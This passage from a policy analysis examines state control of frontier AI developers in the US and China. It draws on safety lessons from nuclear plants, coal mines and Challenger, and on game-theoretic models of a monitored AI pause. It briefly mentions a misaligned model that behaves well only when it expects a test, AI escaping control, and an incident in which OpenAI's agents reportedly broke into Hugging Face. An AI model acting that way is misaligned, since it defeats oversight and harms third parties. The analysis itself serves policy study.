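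American analysts often conclude from the same facts that these companies are effectively state assets. The state's shares are weak evidence for this because they give it little say, but its legal and political power is much better evidence. Chinese law requires organizations to support national intelligence work, and a Chinese company has little hope of defeating the central government in court the way Anthropic defeated the US government in California. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to hand over its unpublished models, Liang would almost certainly have to comply.

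The American view is therefore largely right about an emergency but misleading about ordinary business, in which Liang chooses his investors, research goals and release dates. These decisions determine how fast Chinese AI develops unless the government intervenes.

### Military work

The Cairo Review also argues that Chinese AI labs, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, have not been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, as far as the evidence shows. Public procurement records suggest that this claim is too broad.

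In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and related organizations. The official also said DeepSeek had provided technology services to military research institutions, but published no evidence. That October, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from military bodies that year mentioning DeepSeek, and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

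These records prove military demand for the models, but not that their developers did the work. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a contractor can build a military system without the company's help or knowledge. Researchers linked to the Chinese military did the same with Meta's Llama model. The US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernize China's military. Zhipu disputes the allegation, and the listing does not document a contract.

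Some other AI companies have clearer military ties. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contracts the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. A subsidiary of iFlytek, which trains large language models, was among the frequent winners.

No public contract shows that DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot has military involvement as close as Anthropic's. But the Chinese military keeps many contracts secret, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to think such work isn't happening.

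### The five questions

1. *Who decides the pace and the release date?* Developers mostly do. The state can delay a public launch through registration, and it affects the pace of training through chips, electricity and permission to raise money.
2. *Who bears the losses?* Founders and private investors bear most of them at DeepSeek. State funds and state-owned companies would lose what they invested, and local taxpayers pay for the subsidies. Because many Chinese models are open, people in any country could suffer the harm if one proved dangerous.
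3. *Who can order a stop?* Beijing could almost certainly stop any developer in China, and probably all of them, with less legal resistance than Washington would face. There is no public case of its stopping a training run for safety reasons, and it could not recall weights that a company had already published.
4. *Is the rival to be beaten a company or a state?* Developers compete with one another and with American companies, while the government wants to depend less on the United States. Since the companies still set the pace, steering has not converted the commercial race, whatever China's leaders may want from superintelligence.
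5. *Would a rival government answer with a program of its own?* State funds and registration rules give it little reason to, but military use gives it a stronger one. Foreign officials also know how quickly Beijing could take control of its developers, so they may prepare for a national program that does not yet exist.

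## Whether state ownership makes dangerous work safer

Neither the United States nor China has nationalized a frontier AI developer, so the evidence on whether state ownership makes dangerous work safer has to come from other industries. In theory, state ownership could make such work safer or more dangerous. A public owner has no shareholders demanding profits, which removes one reason to neglect safety. But it may have political reasons to hurry, and the inspectors who check its work may answer to the same politicians as the owner does.

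### When governments inspect governments

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do similar work under the same US environmental laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. The comparison adjusts for past violations, local poverty and some features of each facility, such as size.

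| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violation | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | About 1 percent less likely | No |
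| Fine after a clean-air violation | About 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke some clean-air rule in a typical year, so public ownership added only about one percentage point. The gap was largest for monitoring violations, in which a water utility fails to take samples, analyze them properly or report the results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider these the better test of management, because a utility can't control how clean its water source is.

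Ownership may not explain all of this. Governments often run the hospitals and utilities that nobody else wants, and the adjustments may not fully capture how hard those are to run. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution to their analysis, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. Also, most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, which have much less political power than a national AI project would.

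Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that penalties work less well on governments. A fine on a public utility takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and the regulator cannot easily close a town's only water supplier. A private utility can usually recover the cost of compliance from its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. Public bodies can also ask politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

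### The plants that regulated themselves

The Energy Department and its predecessors owned the nuclear weapons plants, set most of their nuclear safety rules, and enforced those rules with their own staff. In testimony to Congress, the Department of Energy (1995) traced this arrangement to the urgency and secrecy of building nuclear weapons, beginning with the Manhattan Project. The department was also the only federal agency exempt from regulation by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, according to High Country News' *Workers need protection*, and it had long put production goals ahead of worker safety.

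*Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995), a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the government had paid little attention to the environmental effects of nuclear weapons production from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The cleanup could cost up to $1 trillion. The Department of Energy had received more than $23 billion for it between 1989 and 1993 but had not finished the work at any major facility.

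Outsiders forced most of the changes at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. In 1984, environmental groups won a court ruling that federal hazardous-waste law applied to a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts, and its private operator, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created an independent safety board for the plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. A decade later, the department still relied on its own staff to ensure safety at nearly all its facilities, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998). GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) describes how the department then tested external regulation at a few sites and disagreed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about whether the benefits justified the cost.

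We cannot know whether private owners would have done better, because no private company owned a nuclear weapons industry. Private chemical companies also left badly polluted sites in the same decades, and private contractors ran the weapons plants day to day. But the government could have supervised those contractors through a separate agency, as it did with civilian reactors from 1975, after Congress moved their regulation out of the agency that promoted nuclear power.

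### What secrecy hid

The Manhattan Project had a good safety record by the usual measure. According to the Army's official history, 62 workers died and 3,879 suffered disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate about 62 percent below private industry's. The project had money for safety staff and medical care, and its leaders took ordinary industrial accidents seriously even in wartime.

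Those figures leave out illnesses that appeared years later and harm to people off the sites. The Hanford plant in Washington State released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly between 1944 and 1947, and nearby residents did not learn of this until 1986. Project doctors also began injecting hospital patients with plutonium in 1945 to study how the body absorbs it. A presidential committee that investigated the experiments 50 years later found that officials had kept them secret partly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment.

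Secrecy also kept information from the workers who needed it. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague from Los Alamos visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and found workers handling enriched uranium in water, unaware that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. The Army explained the danger to them only after Feynman, on instructions from Los Alamos, warned that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told.

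A 1977 internal report estimated that a plant at Oak Ridge had lost or could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury. The Energy Department did not release the report until 1983, after a local newspaper had asked for it.

### When a shutdown costs the owner money

Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's 103 commercial reactors to independent power companies. The sales are a test of incentives rather than of public ownership, because most of the sellers were private companies too. Regulators had set the old owners' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost income whenever a reactor stopped.

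Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, exposed their workers to less radiation, and produced considerably more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their reactors better because safety incidents can lead to long and expensive shutdowns.

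Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and it was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that the profit motive did not make these reactors noticeably more dangerous.

Hausman stresses that her explanation requires a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that an owner with limited liability has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Her data contain no catastrophes, only smaller events that she presumes become more common as the risk of disaster rises. An owner about to close a plant might also skip repairs, because it has little future income to protect.

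Some evidence suggests that slow, demanding regulators improve safety. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that reactors with longer licensing reviews had fewer reportable safety events. But reviews grew longer in the 1970s, so the reactors with the longest reviews may also have had newer designs.

### Chinese coal mines

According to official figures, the death rate in China's small township and village mines in the mid-2000s was several times that in the largest state mines. But the large mines also had better equipment, and many small ones operated illegally, so ownership may not explain the gap. A change in who supervised the state mines provides a better test, because their ownership stayed the same.

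Until March 1998, China's central government managed the 94 "key state" coal mines and supervised their safety. It then gave both jobs to the provinces, mainly to make the mines more profitable. In February 2001 it took back safety supervision but left management with the provinces. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) covers deaths in these mines in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. The death rate averaged about 2.5 per million tons of coal over the whole period, and it was higher in the years of provincial supervision by roughly half that average.

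Jia and Nie blame collusion, in which local officials let mines use dangerous methods in return for money or shares. To test this, they looked at whether the vice-governor in charge of safety was a native of the province, since natives probably had closer ties to mine managers. When provinces supervised the mines, death rates were about twice as high if the vice-governor was a native. Death rates were lower where more newspapers circulated.

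The evidence fits collusion better than pressure to make a profit, which could also explain the rise in deaths. The provinces kept control of management after 2001, but the extra deaths linked to local officials disappeared once supervision returned to Beijing. The evidence is limited, because provincial supervision lasted only three years and the results for the number of accidents were imprecise. In the version they published in 2017, Jia and Nie call the link between decentralization and deaths a correlation.

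The study also found that fewer miners died before 1998, when one central ministry was both owner and regulator, than when the provinces held both roles. This complicates the idea that an owner should never regulate itself. Distance from the mine managers may have mattered more than a formal separation of the two roles.

Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found a similar problem across Chinese companies. Workers in companies whose executives had good political connections died at five times the rate of workers in other companies, according to Dawn (2015), but the version of the study in an academic journal put the figure at two to three times. The difference was smaller in provinces where officials needed to meet safety targets to win promotion.

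China's government later made mining much safer. Deaths in coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, by the official count. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, thinks the figures almost certainly reflect real progress. He gives much of the credit to government policy, along with economic growth and changes in the labor market. But when Shanxi province forced small mines to merge into larger, mostly state-owned companies, China Labour Bulletin warned against relying on nationalization, because miners in both state and private mines had no chance to stand up for themselves.

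### The night before Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They worried that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. The seals had never flown below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast for that night was in the 20s.

NASA managers challenged the advice of Thiokol's engineers not to launch Challenger. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

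The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion, and the safety office at the NASA center in charge of the boosters reported to the managers whose work it checked.

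The commission also blamed the schedule. The government had made the shuttle the main launcher for nearly all American satellites, and NASA planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990, though it had flown only nine in 1985. A private company might also have set an unrealistic target, but NASA's came from political promises about what the shuttle would do, and abandoning it would have meant admitting that the policy had failed.

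The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to regard seal damage as acceptable after seeing it on flight after flight, and that managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives. All four earlier flights with seals at 63 degrees or below had shown heat damage, as had three of the 20 warmer flights, but nobody compared those figures that night.

Earlier successful flights had made the shuttle look safer than it was. Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. At that rate, there was a 70 percent chance that all 24 flights before Challenger would succeed, so their success was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

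### What carries over to AI

Of the problems at the weapons plants, self-regulation applies most directly to AI. If a government took over its frontier developers, the officials responsible for the project's success would probably also have power over its inspectors. As the weapons plants show, such an arrangement can last a long time. An inspectorate as independent as the FDA would help, but outsiders would also need a way to challenge the project in court, as they did over Oak Ridge.

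A state-owned lab would also face political targets. Governments can still put safety ahead of schedule, as NASA did when it delayed Apollo after a fatal fire and regulators did when they held back vaccines during Operation Warp Speed. But the Challenger disaster shows that the power to delay isn't enough if warnings never reach the people who hold it. A nationalized lab would also need politicians to pay for a long delay, and they might see a quiet year of safety research as a failure.

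Secrecy is probably more dangerous in AI than it was in the weapons plants. Investigators could still measure the plants' radiation and mercury decades later, but a misaligned model might leave no comparable trace, especially if it learned to behave well whenever it expected a test. The monitoring violations at public utilities are a warning for AI, since the public can't directly notice when a developer skips an evaluation.

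The incentive that Hausman describes applies only partly to AI developers. A reactor that malfunctions often has to stop, so its owner loses money long before a catastrophe. An AI developer can keep selling its products after a serious incident, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator could create a similar incentive by suspending models after incidents, but only if it could tell which incidents were early signs of something worse.

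Reactor inspectors know many of those signs. They understand how a reactor can lose its cooling water and overheat, so they can check pumps and count emergency shutdowns. Feynman could demonstrate the shuttle's weakness by putting a piece of the seal in ice water. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an advanced AI system could escape control, so a lab could follow every rule and still be unsafe. China learned from repeated disasters in its mines, but a government cannot learn that way about AI if the first disaster might be irreversible.

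The burden of proof is especially important. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers felt that NASA wanted them to prove the launch was unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it was safe. AI researchers who suspect misalignment will rarely be able to prove it. If officials demand proof before they allow a delay, a state lab will go ahead when it understands its system least.

The main safety benefit of a takeover is that it would end competition between developers at home, which none of these cases tests. In the earlier calculation based on Gan's model, merging three companies that faced an equal foreign rival lowered the probability of catastrophe from 81 to 53 percent. If the state project worked at the same speed but less carefully, and this raised the total hazard by 29 percent, the largest gap that Konisky and Teodoro found, the probability would be 62 percent. If the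 hazard doubled, as death rates did in Chinese provinces with local safety chiefs, the probability would be 78 percent. At about 2.2 times the hazard, the merger would bring no benefit. These figures show only how much carelessness would cancel the gain, because missed water tests and mining deaths do not measure the risk of losing control of AI.

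## How rival governments read each other's involvement

When a government takes more control of its AI developers, officials abroad can usually see the change but not the reason for it. The government may want to slow the developers down, protect their secrets or turn their models into weapons. Foreign governments have a reason to assume the worst, because one that wrongly assumes a harmless purpose could fall dangerously behind.

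In what political scientists call the security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself, another state mistakes them for preparations to attack and responds, and both end up less safe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that states are especially likely to threaten each other by accident when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike, as they often do in AI. A model that finds software flaws can help a government repair its own networks or break into a rival's, and the NSA, which reportedly uses Mythos, is responsible for both.

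### What looks military from abroad

The seven arrangements differ in how much foreigners can see and how military they look. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Arrangement | What foreigners can see | How military it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The contract, but not what the model does on classified networks | Very, if the buyer is a defense ministry or spy agency |
| Subsidy | Usually the amount and the recipient | Little, since the same chips and power serve ordinary customers |
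| Loan guarantee | Usually the amount and the borrower | Little |
| Equity stake | The size of the stake, though not always its special rights | Little for a passive fund, more with a veto |
| Security mandate | The effect on foreign users, but often not the reason | Somewhat, especially if it singles out foreigners |
| Directed research | Public goals, but not secret projects | Depends on the goals |
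| Nationalization | The takeover, but not its purpose | Very |

Close ties between a developer and the state can also make an accident look like an attack. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in, which would be harder if the developer had engineers inside the NSA.

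The two governments have begun to address this risk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding only if each side believed the other.

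### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

On March 3, 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking with leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids and other sensitive networks. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that Washington was asking technology companies to "directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets" and that China would protect its cyber security "with all measures necessary" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Each side described its own measures as a reaction to the other's. The reporter had quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plan a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

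Eight days later, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted military use of American AI. He said people must keep control of all AI weapons, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also warned of "technological runaway" and a future like the film *The Terminator*, as quoted in Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*. This comes close to a warning about loss of control, but Jiang gave up nothing by making it, and the Chinese military buys AI too.

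Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have written about the American contracts in more detail and with less alarm. In June, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Drawing the Line* (2026) examined the Pentagon's announcement that eight companies would supply AI for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. It argued that buying from many suppliers makes it harder for any one company to enforce its own rules. It also noted that Google's contract reportedly contains language against mass surveillance and poorly supervised autonomous weapons, but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

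The Fudan center recommended clearer rules, records of what the AI advised and reviews after operations, rather than urging China to match the American program. It accepted one of the Pentagon's arguments against Anthropic, that company restrictions could transfer some security decisions to firms without a democratic mandate. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at the center, agreed with Anthropic that current language models are not predictable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons, according to Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*.

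Chinese media commentary was harsher. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes glee that Washington had come to see a company known for warning about China as a security risk. The scholar Gao Lingyun said that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government. Other commentators asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can force access to it, a question American officials have long asked about Chinese technology. The Atlantic Council thinks Beijing benefits from making American AI policy look chaotic to Chinese readers. The commentary is therefore better evidence of what Beijing wants people to think than of what its leaders believe.

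These March statements predate June reports that the NSA was using Mythos against foreign networks. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers work at the NSA to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the engineers' work there and the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington will override a company's values whenever AI becomes strategically important.

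The Cairo Review also predicts that Beijing will see the June order against Fable 5 as further evidence that American labs belong to a national-security system, rather than mainly as a safety dispute. This is a forecast, not a report of what Chinese officials said, but it is plausible because the order barred foreigners and gave no technical details. American executives may have made this reading more likely by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did when he likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If Chinese officials already believe that the labs and the government work together, they may hear such remarks as statements of government policy.

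### How Washington reads Chinese policy

American officials are similarly suspicious. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies that it says support China's military. A Chinese spokesman accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security (Zhang, 2026, *China slams US for labeling Chinese companies as supporting military*).

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted capabilities from American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The accusation does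 not show that Beijing directed the distillation, because a company could do it on its own to catch up cheaply. But a commercial dispute starts to look like a conflict between states when intelligence agencies publish the complaint.

Both governments have some basis for their suspicions. Beijing could almost certainly compel its developers to cooperate, and Washington has put American models on classified networks. But this does not mean that either government already controls the pace of its country's AI development.

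### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China isn't evidently racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and China's public words and actions do not suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that a foreign threat would justify.

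They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. But they warn that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that one is under way.

There is also evidence against the view that China is showing restraint in AI development. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as his company's long-term goal. The article by Rendall and his colleagues itself cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. State institutions have also invested in DeepSeek, and China's proposed export controls on AI weaken the argument based on its lack of technology controls. A shortage of chips may also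 explain part of the apparent restraint.

None of this shows that China's leaders have ordered a race to superintelligence. The 2017 plan was about leading an industry, Wu runs a private company, and DeepSeek's founder still controls his. Rendall and his colleagues therefore seem right about the public record, though a secret program remains possible. If they are also right about Beijing's intentions, an American crash program to beat China to superintelligence could prompt China to start racing.

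Abraham and colleagues model two countries choosing between normal AI development and a faster, riskier kind. Both tend to choose the faster kind if the advantage of finishing first looks larger than the risks. If the risks look larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. A government that justifies a national project by saying that superintelligence will decide the balance of power tells its rival that finishing first is extremely valuable. The model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, so it leaves out the misunderstandings that can make the security dilemma worse.

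### Why restraint needs a treaty

State involvement can also make a race easier to stop, because governments can sign treaties, send inspectors into foreign data centers, and agree on a delay. Companies can't do the first two, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on a delay even with domestic competitors.

A government that slows only its own developers can let a foreign rival overtake them. Gan models this by adding a foreign follower. The common rule that cut the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent for companies without a foreign rival would let the follower overtake after about 13.6 months. The best steady pace that keeps the lead, without extra safety research, leaves a 57 percent probability of catastrophe worldwide, compared with 80 percent if both countries race.

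Some rules for domestic developers can make the world less safe. In one case Gan models, a limit on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's AI when he ignores the follower. When he includes the follower, the same limit raises the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level.

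A mutual pause works much better in the model. If both countries stop work on stronger AI for 24 months but continue safety research, the probability falls to 7 percent. This figure assumes the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the other country's project remains dangerous after that, the probability is 79 percent.

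### A year to respond

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's progress. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and its own research is slow, so it needs more than six months to catch up.

With constant research speeds, the catch-up time equals the lead multiplied by

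(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion is 3.9 times as important, the formula gives 2.0, so a six-month lead provides 12 months. Gan took both the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would be consistent with them. The 12 months are therefore an assumption, not a finding.

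If a follower cheats during a pause, the leader has until the follower catches up to discover the cheating and respond. This time shrinks as the pause goes on, because each country keeps adding computing power even though neither may use it to train stronger AI. A follower that begins to cheat after 12 months needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that begins after 24 months needs 5.7.

### Why an agreement can run out

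Gan then asks whether both governments would accept a 36-month pause and keep to it. He scores mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, a race at 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances at 0.6. A secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time scores 3.2 for the country that makes it.

1. Suppose the other side has probability p of discovering a cheat in time. It then resumes its own research, and the cheat gets only the value of a race. Cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), which is no more than 2.5 if p is at least 32 percent.
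2. With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of discovery requires a detection rate of about 0.032 a month. In general, the required rate is 0.383 divided by the window in months, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the detection rate. Mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month.
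4. The countries can afford enough monitoring only if the window is at least 0.383 divided by 0.056, or about 6.9 months. It shrinks to that length in month 18.9.

After that date, voluntary cooperation fails even if neither country has cheated and the gap between them hasn't changed. The date depends heavily on the circumstances.

| Change from the main example | Both countries can sustain the pause through |
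|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

(Month 31.8 is also where the model stops applying, because the pause would then end before a cheat could catch up.)

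The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any period in the table. By the model's logic, the two countries could stop the window from shrinking if they also froze their stocks of chips. They would then have to control chip production or deliveries as well as research.

These dates also depend on the chosen values, some of which Gan says have no evidence behind them. If governments believed his 75 percent scenario, the leader would at first rather wait than restart such a deadly race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. An agreement would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

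A 32 percent chance of discovery may also be too low for a government that fears losing everything, because a cheat would still have a 68 percent chance of success. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would take an initial detection rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### Sabotage instead of restraint

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the research organization RAND, models the United States and China as players in a game who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Destabilizing new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that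 accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

Gan's model gives a similarly bleak result without monitoring, because each country then prefers to advance regardless of what the other does. Even with good monitoring, a race remains possible, and governments could fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. But the model assumes that countries can buy information about each other and can't attack each other's projects, so its results are more useful for designing an agreement than for predicting whether governments will sign one.

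Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable its project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons.

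Deterrence of this kind would also require each government to judge when the other was making a bid for dominance. A state takeover meant to slow developers down could look like such a bid. It might also concentrate a country's best AI in a few state facilities, leaving a rival fewer targets to attack.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against AI-enabled attacks, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. This could also make an agreement easier, because a secret lead would be worth less. If such defenses lowered the value of successful cheating in Gan's example from 3.2 to 2.8 and changed nothing else, the countries would need a window of only 3.3 months, and the pause could last about as long as it would if monitoring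 costs were halved. Backup power and well-defended networks also look less threatening than a new cyber weapon.

### How much control a promise requires

A government can't promise another state that its companies will stop unless it can make them. In the pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited facilities. A government would not need to own a company to do this, but it would need the power to demand information, admit foreign inspectors to private property and punish anyone who trained a model elsewhere.

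International inspectors have visited private chemical plants since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A 1998 US law made American companies cooperate and let officials seek a warrant if one refused. AI would be harder to inspect, because the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model, and inspectors might learn valuable secrets. Both problems would remain even if the government owned the chips.

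Licensing could therefore be enough. A government could license large training runs on the condition that developers accept inspection. The license should also specify how soon training may resume if the other country cheats, since a two-month delay would end cooperation eight months earlier in Gan's example. The June 2026 executive order does not authorize this, so a president would probably need new legislation to keep such a promise. Beijing could more easily force its developers to comply, but foreigners checking what it did would have less help from independent courts and journalists.

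State ownership might even make a government's promise less believable. A government that wanted to cheat could order its own laboratory to do so. With private companies, it would have to involve executives and employees who might refuse or talk, as employees did when they publicly opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. This safeguard is modest, because secrecy laws could silence many of them.

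Licenses for private companies would not cover a government's own computers either. An agreement would have to let inspectors into military and intelligence data centers. Otherwise, a government could stop its companies' research and continue the same work itself. The more AI work a state moves into classified facilities, the more of those facilities it would have to open to its rival.
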